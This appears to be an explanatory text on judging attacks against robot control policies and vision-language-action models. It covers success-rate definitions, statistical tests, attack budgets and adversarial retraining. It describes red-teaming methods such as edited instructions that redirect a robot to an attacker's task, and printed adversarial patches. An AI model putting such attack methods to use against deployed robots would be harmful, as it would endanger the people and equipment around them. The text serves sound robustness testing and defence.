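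If 23,000 independent random attacks cause no failure, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.013% of attacks drawn in the same way would succeed. A learned attacker's unsuccessful rollouts provide no such limit, because the attacker chooses each attack based on earlier ones and may have spent most of its rollouts on variations of one ineffective attack.

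## How should a reported attack result be judged?

An attack result can mislead even if every number in it is correct. Two studies can report very different figures for the same experiment, and an apparent effect may come from chance, a changed task or a fault in the simulator.

### What does "attack success rate" mean?

Some studies report the share of attacked runs that fail, while others report how far the attack lowers the victim's success rate. The two figures differ whenever the victim sometimes fails without an attack. In tests by Han and colleagues, the VLA π0-FAST failed 14.5% of its runs without an attack, so an attack that did nothing would have a success rate of 14.5% by the first measure and zero by the second.

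The result for the query-based TMA patch on the same model depends on the comparison:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacked runs that failed | 31.3% |
| Increase over clean runs | 16.8 points |
| Increase over runs with an ordinary picture | 10.5 points |

The last row best measures what the optimisation added, because an ordinary picture in the same place also caused some failures.

How attack success is defined can reverse a ranking of results. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, tested a printed patch on two tasks with a real arm. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on the first task and from 58% to 8% on the second. The patch did more damage to the first task if we compare the drops (60 and 50 percentage points), but more to the second if we compare the failure rates under attack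 (88% and 92%).

Wang and colleagues also use a score that gives partial credit for delay. A failed run scores 1. A slower but successful run scores the number of extra steps divided by the number of steps between the robot's normal finish and the limit. If a robot normally needs 120 steps, takes 170 under attack and has a limit of 220, the attack scores about 0.5. On the Long suite, one older patch attack on OpenVLA had a failure rate of 12.0% but a delay-adjusted score of 73.3%. Even the failure rate is hard to interpret, because OpenVLA failed 46.3% of runs on the same suite without any attack in tests by Han and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of the model or selected their runs differently.

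Some studies leave out cases that the victim cannot handle normally. Puthumanaillam and colleagues do this for their redirection attack, which succeeds in similar shares of the remaining cases against OpenVLA (91.8%) and OpenVLA-OFT (93.9%). But when plainly asked, OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in only 69.4% of all selected cases, compared with 94.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. The attack therefore redirected at most about 64% of all selected cases for OpenVLA and 89% for OpenVLA-OFT.

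An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. This search can try up to 128 edited instructions in full rollouts and needs only one to work, whereas SABER gets one attempt per test episode. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 128 attempts would succeed 72% of the time.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this problem in attacks on language models to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

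### Is the difference larger than chance?

Wu and colleagues tested SABER on 12 held-out tasks with five episodes each, which gives 60 runs per victim. The VLA π0.5 succeeded in 58 clean runs and 48 attacked runs, a drop of 16.7 points. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is

$$0.967-0.800\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.967\times0.033}{60}+\frac{0.800\times0.200}{60}}\ \approx\ 0.167\pm0.111$$

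The true drop could therefore be anywhere from about 6 to 28 points. The result is good evidence that the attack has some effect, but a poor estimate of its size.

The 60 runs are probably not fully independent, because they cover only 12 tasks, and the five episodes of each task have much in common. Seven of the ten extra failures came from the Goal suite, which contributed only three test tasks. If outcomes within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 runs would give about as much information as $60/(1+4\times0.5)=20$ independent ones, and the interval for the drop in success rate would run from about −3 to 36 points. SABER also lowered the success of the five other victims, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but all six were tested on the same 12 tasks. Testing more tasks would therefore help more than running more episodes of these 12.

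SABER's 2.2-point lead over GPT-5-mini, about one episode in 60, is much less certain. With 60 episodes per attacker, the 95% interval would extend from about −12 to 16 points, so either attacker could be better. A study would need about 5,000 episodes per attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference this small.

Results for single tasks or suites are even less precise. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated robot benchmark, estimates that ten runs give a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 runs before drawing conclusions about an individual task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a robotics team that runs each task 50 times per condition on hardware and 200 times in simulation. The team also randomises the order of the policies and tests them blind so that an operator's expectations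 don't affect the result.

### Would the victim have failed anyway?

A tester can reduce the influence of chance by running the victim twice from each starting scene, once with the attack and once without. Only pairs with different outcomes are informative. If the attack has no effect, a change from success to failure should be as likely as the reverse. McNemar's test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

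This test can be applied to SABER's published totals if each attacked run started from the same scene as its clean run. Only two clean runs of π0.5 failed, so at most two runs can have changed from failure to success. The split between runs that changed to failure and runs that changed to success must therefore lie between 10 to 0 and 12 to 2. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 12 to 2 about 1.3% of the time. Pairing strengthens the evidence for these episodes, although the test still treats the pairs as independent.

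Paired results also reveal changes that cancel out in the totals. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) tested VLAs in 400 matched cases under six kinds of disturbance, including camera shifts and rewording, applied one at a time and then all together. With OpenVLA-OFT at medium severity, 13.5% of cases failed only when the disturbances were combined. Another 13.75% succeeded under the combination even though at least one disturbance caused a failure alone. The net difference was only 0.25 points, but the outcome changed in more than a quarter of cases.

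Repeating a clean run shows how much the victim's success rate varies without an attack. *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) repeated the same experiment ten times on the same scenes with one version of GR00T N1.5. The success rate ranged from 12% to 28% with ten trials per scene, and from 19.6% to 22.6% with 100. π0.5 should vary less on LIBERO because it rarely fails there. Sawada and Kasahara measured a clean success rate of 96.2% over 2,000 runs, so SABER's baseline of 58 successes in 60 was not unusually lucky.

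Repeating the clean run matters most when a study counts only cases whose first clean run succeeded. Suppose a victim fails 14.5% of its runs purely by chance. An attack with no effect would then appear to succeed in 14.5% of the selected cases, because success on the first run doesn't make success on the second more likely. If the failures always came from the same difficult scenes, the selection would remove those scenes and the same attack would score zero. A second clean run of each selected case distinguishes these possibilities.

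Repeating the attacked runs is also worthwhile, because the result can change with the random seed. In one comparison by Sawada and Kasahara, combining the disturbances lowered π0.5's success by 7 points (interval 0.5 to 13.5), but by only 3 points with a new seed.

### Did the victim fail, or did the task change?

If an attacker changes "put the bowl on the stove" to "put the bowl on the plate", a robot that puts the bowl on the plate has followed its instructions. The simulator still records a failure because it checks for a bowl on the stove. SABER's success rate may therefore include some runs in which the robot correctly followed the altered instruction.

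A small edit can change an instruction's meaning. Replacing "stove" with "plate" takes four character substitutions, well below SABER's average edit. Many robot instructions are also short. The next table compares the average edit by SABER's task-failure attacker with the length of one instruction from each suite, as printed by Wang and colleagues.

| Suite | Example task | Instruction length | Average edit | Edit as a share of length |
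|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Move a bowl to a plate | 82 characters | 13.4 | 16% |
| Object | Put soup in a basket | 52 characters | 13.2 | 25% |
| Goal | Open a drawer | 37 characters | 10.3 | 28% |
| Long | Put a book in a caddy | 66 characters | 15.1 | 23% |

Staying far below SABER's generous 200-character budget therefore says little about whether an edit is minor.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues check meaning much more strictly. They allow at most 12 changed characters and reject any text that names the attacker's target, uses a synonym for it or tells the robot to ignore the original command. They fix the list of forbidden words before the search begins. An edited instruction must then pass three further checks:

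- After spelling correction, a program must extract the same action, object, spatial relation and destination as in the original.
- The original must be the closest match among the robot's known commands, by a clear margin.
- A language model must judge, with at least 80% confidence, that both versions ask for the same task.

Requiring all three checks to pass protects against a mistake by any one of them. These checks work better for misspellings than for natural rewording, which may use words the program does not recognise. For freer edits, a tester could show people the original and edited instructions, without revealing how the robot behaved, and ask whether both describe the same result.

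It is also useful to compare an attack with harmless rewording, because if ordinary paraphrases cause as many failures, the robot has a language problem but the attacker has added little. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports results for paraphrased instructions separately from those for visual changes, using 4,092 episodes for each of three random seeds.

A control with random edits shows how much the attacker's choices matter. SABER's tests lacked one, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues included one on the Goal suite. Random edits that passed their checks redirected π0.5 in 11.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for the full search.

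### Did the methods have equal budgets?

A method that tries more attacks should find more failures, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number of rollouts or queries. Han and colleagues compared their patch attack, DURA, with the query-based version of TMA this way. DURA caused failures in 49% of runs with 128 queries per update and in 100% with 2,048, while TMA stayed between about 40% and 48% at every budget they tested. Testing only the smallest budget would have shown little difference between them, so results at several budgets are more informative than a single figure.

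A comparison of attacks should also count the rollouts used for training. GPT-5-mini needed none, whereas SABER trained on 28 tasks with eight episodes each, or 224 starting cases. With a hypothetical group size of eight, one pass through these cases would take 1,792 attacked rollouts and 224 clean ones. Wu and colleagues do not report the actual total, so we cannot calculate how many training rollouts SABER needed for its small lead.

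Average query counts can mislead if they leave out failed searches. Suppose half the searches succeed after 100 queries each and the other half stop without success after 1,000 each. The average over successful searches is 100 queries, but the tester used 1,100 queries per success.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues report an average of this kind, 41.6 queries per success against π0.5 on Goal. That figure also seems too low for their stated counting method, which includes the initial feasibility checks. π0.5 outputs five actions per query in their tests, and its clean Goal rollouts averaged 105 actions in SABER's tests. Running the original task and the attacker's task once each at that length would take about 42 queries before the search tested any edits. Scoring the candidate edits should then take many more.

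Even when the budget is fair, a comparison can be misleading if the program counts failures differently for each method. This happened in the driving tests, where the program did not record random search's collisions.

The test cases should also be new to the attacker. SABER's are, but its training and test tasks come from the same four LIBERO suites, so its results are better evidence about new LIBERO tasks than about a different kitchen or robot.

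Puthumanaillam and colleagues searched for an edit in one fixed episode, then measured its success with a single final rollout of the same episode. This test can show that a weakness exists in that episode, but not that the edit works with other random seeds or starting positions.

### Did the attack exploit a simulator fault?

An attacker earns the same reward whether the robot drops a bowl or the simulator lets the bowl sink through the table. A tester should first watch recordings of the failures and look for overlapping objects, impossible forces or errors in the success check. The tester should then try to reproduce the failures with smaller time steps or in another simulator. If a failure disappears, it may depend on how the original simulation calculates contact.

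A trial on a real robot is stronger evidence than a simulation. Shi and colleagues ran the same attack on a simulated and a physical ANYmal, and both lost their balance. Wang and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real arm, with 50 trials per condition, and performance on the first task fell by 60 points (95% interval about 45 to 75). A simulator fault is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the trials did not include an ordinary picture as a control, so they do not show how much of the drop came from the optimised pattern.

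Hardware trials do not always test the failures found in simulation. Puthumanaillam and colleagues retrained their VLAs for a small physical arm before attacking them. The attacks' success shows that real robots can have the same kind of weakness, but it does not confirm each simulated failure.

If hardware time is limited, a tester can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) studies how to do this while keeping valid confidence intervals for real performance. Its calculation assumes that the test environments are a random sample of those the robot will meet. An attacker deliberately chooses unusual environments, so the failures it finds cannot be used directly as that sample.

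### What if no attack succeeds?

Finding no failures does not mean that the failure rate is zero. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 300 runs, the upper limit is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

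In SABER's tests, GR00T N1.5 completed all 15 attacked runs on the Object suite, so the reported attack success rate was 0%. The rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 20% on the true rate, and the exact formula gives 18%. If attacks succeeded 18% of the time, the model would still have a 5% chance of completing all 15 runs. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the runs covered only three tasks.

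To use this rule with a learned attacker, a tester should freeze the attacker after training and then make $n$ new runs on randomly chosen cases. The limit applies only to that attacker and the range of cases sampled.

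## Does training against a learned attacker make a robot more robust?

Training against a learned attacker usually protects a robot from that attacker, and sometimes from attackers it has not faced. But it can leave other weaknesses unfixed or make the robot worse at its normal task.

### The objective and the two procedures

Ideally, training would find the victim that performs best under its own worst attacker:

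$$\max_{\pi_v}\ \min_{\nu}\ J(\pi_v,\nu),\qquad J(\pi_v,\nu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

Here $\pi_v$ is the victim's policy, $\nu$ is the attacker and $r_t$ is the victim's reward at step $t$. Nobody can solve the inner minimisation exactly for a realistic robot, so the victim has to train against whatever attackers can be found.

The simpler procedure retrains the victim on a finished attacker:

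1. Train an attacker against the fixed victim.
2. Fix the attacker and continue training the victim, with the attacker active in some or all of its rollouts.
3. Fix the retrained victim and train a new attacker against it.

The last step is to test the victim, but any one attacker $\hat\nu$ gives only an upper bound on the victim's worst-case reward, since $J(\pi_v,\hat\nu)\ge\min_\nu J(\pi_v,\nu)$. The old attacker's bound is likely to be loose because the victim has just trained against it.

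Alternating training switches between the two much sooner:

1. Fix the attacker, run the victim under attack and update the victim.
2. Fix the victim, run it again and update the attacker.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

Either procedure can cycle without making the robot more robust. Suppose a robot can brace against a push from the left or from the right, and falls if the push comes from the other side. If it braces on the left, the attacker learns to push from the right. The robot then learns to brace on the right, and the attacker switches back to the left. Each time, the robot learns to withstand the previous attacker, but its worst-case fall rate stays at 100%. Choosing a side at random for each push would lower that rate to 50%.

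### Retraining on a finished attacker

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner kept falling over when the attacker, playing as the blocker, lay on the ground. Gleave and colleagues retrained one version of the runner against only this attacker and another against either the attacker or a normal blocker, chosen at random before each game. The attacker's win rate fell from almost 90% to about 10% against both versions.

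The runner trained only against the attacker lost its ability to play against a normal blocker. The runner trained against mixed opponents did better, but the normal blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from just under half.

New attackers then beat both retrained runners at least as often as the first attacker had beaten the original. They won by lying where the runner would trip over them, whereas the first attacker had won without contact. Retraining therefore seems to have removed one weakness and left another. The second weakness probably predates the retraining, since the new attackers also beat the original runner. Gleave and colleagues suggest training against a growing population of opponents, so that the victim is less likely to forget how to handle old attacks.

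Shi and colleagues had more success with the walking controller from the Subterranean Challenge. They continued its original training in simulation but replaced the usual random disturbances with the learned attacker 5% of the time. They kept the share low because frequent attacks can make a controller overcautious.

A new attacker failed to topple the robot after its controller was retrained. With the original controller, the robot had fallen under orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, but with the retrained one it stayed up under errors of up to 5 degrees, both in simulation and on the physical robot. An operator also pushed the physical robot during the test. On a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, the robot quickly lost its balance with the original controller but recovered with the retrained one.

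The extra robustness did little harm to normal walking. Across four types of terrain, the average error in following the commanded speed changed by no more than 0.008 metres per second. Average joint torque rose by at most 0.42 newton-metres and fell by 1.76 on rough ground.

The failed re-attack does not rule out remaining weaknesses, and the protection from retraining can be narrow. Shi and colleagues retrained their simple controller against the attacker that could push sideways in only one direction. A new attacker that could push both ways then toppled the robot, mainly by using the direction missing from the retraining. The protection therefore did not extend to the mirror-image push, though it may still have worked within the original limits, since the new attacker had more freedom.

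Another experiment measured how much force a new attacker needed to make the robot fall. The researchers trained a separate attacker against each of three controllers: one trained without random pushes, one trained with them, and one that had also trained against a learned attacker. Each attacker practised under many force limits and could observe the current one. The researchers then lowered the limit until the robot stayed up. The controller retrained against an attacker withstood the most force, and the benefit was particularly clear on uneven ground. This is a better comparison than testing all three controllers against one old attacker, because each controller faced an attacker trained to exploit its own weaknesses.

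### Training both in alternation

In 2017 Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning, or RARL, which treats training as a zero-sum game between a controller and an attacker that applies forces. They wanted a controller that could cope with changes in properties such as mass and friction.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues applied alternating training to attacks that falsify sensor readings. Their method, ATLA, alternates one PPO update for the victim with one for the attacker. They also gave some victims a memory of earlier readings, which can help a victim work out its true state when an attacker may have falsified the current reading. In their small grid example, a policy with memory almost eliminated the effect of an otherwise perfect attacker.

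Some victims also trained with a smoothness penalty, which discourages large changes in action when a reading changes slightly. The table gives each victim's reward without an attack, then under the most damaging attack.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Smoothness only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
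| Alternation | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Alternation and memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Alternation, memory and smoothness | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Alternation improved the worst result on every robot, but it helped Ant little without the smoothness penalty. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between a poor strategy, which alternation can correct, and a neural network whose output changes too sharply in response to small changes in its input. The second problem may matter more for Ant because it has 111 sensor readings. Memory alone did not make Ant robust, since an Ant with memory but no adversarial training scored −513 under attack.

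The testing makes these results unusually convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 victims for each method, attacked all of them, and reported the one with median robustness. They used six types of attack, including hundreds of attackers per victim, so the gains do not depend on a victim facing only the attacker it trained against.

### Attackers that are too weak or too strong

Training against a weak attacker can leave a robot less robust than ordinary training does. Zhang and colleagues also tested victims that had trained against the critic attack, an older gradient-based method. Under the most damaging attack, these victims scored 291 on Hopper and 733 on Walker2d, compared with 636 and 1,086 after ordinary training.

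Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, the conference version of their work on the Unitree G1, argue that a zero-sum game can also produce weak attackers. The attacker may stop improving, and the victim then adapts too closely to it. They therefore reward the attacker separately for falls and instability, and train it to maximise

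$$V^{\text{adv}}(s)-V^{\text{m}}(s)$$

Here $V^{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's expected reward from state $s$, and $V^{\text{m}}$ is the walking controller's. The attacker gains by endangering the robot as well as by lowering the controller's reward.

When the attacker disturbed the robot at every step during training, the controller became so cautious that it performed worse without disturbances than one trained on random noise. Raising the attacker's penalty for each attacked step from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the trained controller. At a penalty of 10, the attacker acted so rarely that the controller learned little from it.

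After alternating training, the controller succeeded in 97.4% of simulated runs under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attacker, which had defeated the other controllers every time. Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not state whether they trained a new attacker for this test. If they reused the attacker from training, the controller's worst-case success rate may be much lower than 95.7%.

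Their hardware results are easier to interpret. The table shows how often a real G1 crossed each terrain in 20 attempts.

| Controller's training | Slopes | Stairs | Gravel | Sand | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random disturbances | 55% | 45% | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Alternating training | 90% | 85% | 90% | 90% | 95% |

Across all five terrains, successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100. In a separate test, the alternately trained robot completed a 48-second dance, while the other lost its balance after 26 seconds. These tests involved no attacker, so they are evidence that the robot performs better in ordinary difficult conditions, but not that it can resist the worst disturbance.

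An attacker that grows too strong can stop the victim from learning at all. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, explain that the attacker in RARL can learn faster than the controller and apply excessive disturbances, which make training unstable. Their method, CoDRA, scores the attacker by the harm it causes relative to the force it uses:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k\gamma^k\|w_k\|^2\big]}$$

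Here $c_{k+1}$ is the cost of the controller's errors after step $k$, and $w_k$ is the attacker's disturbance. Doubling every disturbance makes the denominator four times as large, so it helps the attacker only if the cost more than quadruples. The controller is still trained to reduce its cost.

Lee and Lee trained each method with 20 random seeds on two simulated balancing tasks. On the harder task, in which a cart balances two linked poles, they tested the controllers under a constant sideways force. At a force of 4, CoDRA's controller fell in 8% of runs, while RARL and the other main baselines fell in 54–100%. At a force of 6, just above the training limit of 5, CoDRA's controller fell in 78% of runs and the others fell in 87–100%.

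Training against the learned attacker helped more than training with random pushes. At a force of 2, a controller trained with random pushes had a cost of 2.54, compared with 0.62 for CoDRA. With a single pole, however, CoDRA had no clear advantage. Its cost at the largest force was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for RARL, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lee and Lee removed the learned attackers before testing CoDRA, and they note that a constant force is not a worst-case test. A new attacker could time its pushes to the movement of the poles, so CoDRA's resistance to learned attacks is still unknown.

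### Retraining VLAs on failures found by search

A tester can use the same idea with searches that do not train an attacker. Srikanth and colleagues retrained VLAs on instructions found by Q-DIG, their search across eight styles of wording. For each task, they divided the 50 existing demonstrations among the original instruction and eight new ones, so they needed no new demonstrations, and they held back two more instructions for testing.

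The next table gives success rates on LIBERO's Goal suite before and after retraining. The rephrased and ERT instructions come from the two comparison methods.

| Test instructions | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.4% → 93.8% | 96.8% → 96.4% | 77.0% → 64.8% |
| Rephrased | 90.3% → 84.7% | 90.7% → 95.7% | 28.2% → 47.7% |
| ERT | 66.2% → 66.9% | 62.3% → 70.8% | 18.1% → 37.6% |
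| Unseen Q-DIG | 63.9% → 88.9% | 67.5% → 73.4% | 33.7% → 55.1% |

All three models improved on unseen Q-DIG instructions. OpenVLA-OFT barely improved on ERT's instructions, however, and its success with ordinary rephrasings fell. Its gain on Q-DIG's instructions did not depend on which two were held back, since repeating the experiment with five different splits gave an average success rate of 87%.

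Retraining on more varied wording does not always help. Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on simple rephrasings reduced its success with the original Goal instructions from 97.4% to 62.2%. But in SimplerEnv, another simulator, rephrasings helped most, raising success on unseen difficult instructions from 37.0% to 60.5%, while Q-DIG raised it to 52.2%. On a real arm pushing a drinks can, retraining with Q-DIG raised success from 0 to 7 out of ten with one unseen instruction and from 8 to 9 with another.

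Zhao and colleagues retrained each VLA on its own successes in difficult scenes. They kept the shortest successful run from each scene in their Q-DEG search where the robot had both failed and succeeded, and added a little of the original training data to limit forgetting. They tested the retrained models on scenes they had left out of training.

| Test scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
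| Standard | 96.8% → 89.6% | 96.2% → 93.8% | 98.4% → 95.6% |
| Random changes | 29.2% → 48.7% | 56.3% → 78.1% | 77.4% → 88.1% |
| Failure-only search | 27.9% → 29.8% | 45.8% → 75.8% | 55.0% → 58.0% |
| Q-DEG | 54.8% → 56.1% | 47.2% → 69.1% | 38.0% → 81.8% |

The largest gain was 43.8 points, for π0.5 on unseen Q-DEG scenes. More than half of that gain may not require Q-DEG's search, because retraining π0.5 on successes from randomly changed scenes raised the same score to 61.8%. π0-FAST barely improved on Q-DEG scenes and lost 7.2 points on the standard ones.

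Zhao and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real arm, with 20 trials per model on each of two tasks. They gave the original model an equal amount of extra training on ordinary demonstrations, so extra training alone is unlikely to explain any difference. The original model often moved its gripper to the same wrong place, while the model retrained with Q-DEG reached the correct bowl more consistently.

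Neither study ran a new search against the retrained models. All the difficult test cases came from methods aimed at the original models or from changes chosen without regard to the retrained ones. This can make retraining look better than it is. Suppose a VLA always fails in 20% of possible scenes, and a search collects some of those scenes. If retraining only moved the failures to a new 20% of all scenes, chosen at random, success in the collected scenes would rise from 0% to 80%, although the robot would fail as often as before. The retrained models improved on several kinds of test scene, so it is unlikely that their failures all just moved elsewhere, but only a new search could show how easy the remaining failures are to find.

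Retraining each robot separately is expensive, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, tried to reuse a defence learned on other tasks. They averaged the changes that adversarial training made to several models' weights and added the result to the image-processing part of a new model. Averaging changes that point in different directions gives a smaller change (two changes of length 1 at right angles average to one of length 0.71), so they rescaled the average using the lengths of the original changes.

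In trials with a physical arm, the defence raised the average success rate under printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%, without adversarial training on the new tasks. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, and found limits to the range of attacks it covers.

### How to re-attack a retrained robot

A fair re-attack gives the new attacker at least as many rollouts as the old one and repeats the training with several random seeds. If each training run has a 50% chance of finding a remaining weakness, five independent runs have about a 3% chance of all missing it. A tester should also train new attackers against the original victim with the same effort, so that a difference in how thoroughly the attackers searched is not mistaken for a difference in robustness.

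The test should also include the old attackers. A new attacker can miss a failure that an old one still causes, and alternating training can make a victim lose an earlier defence. Reporting the worst result over old and new attackers, as Zhang and colleagues did across their attacks in 2021, accounts for both problems. The tester can then widen the budget to include directions or sensors absent from training, but should report those results separately because they test whether the defence extends to new kinds of attack.

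Repeating Q-DEG's search on a retrained VLA would take another 3,200 rollouts, and more if the tester repeated it with several seeds. The tester could instead run the retrained model on scenes saved from the first search. This would take fewer rollouts and could show whether the model still fails in those scenes, but not where it has new weaknesses.
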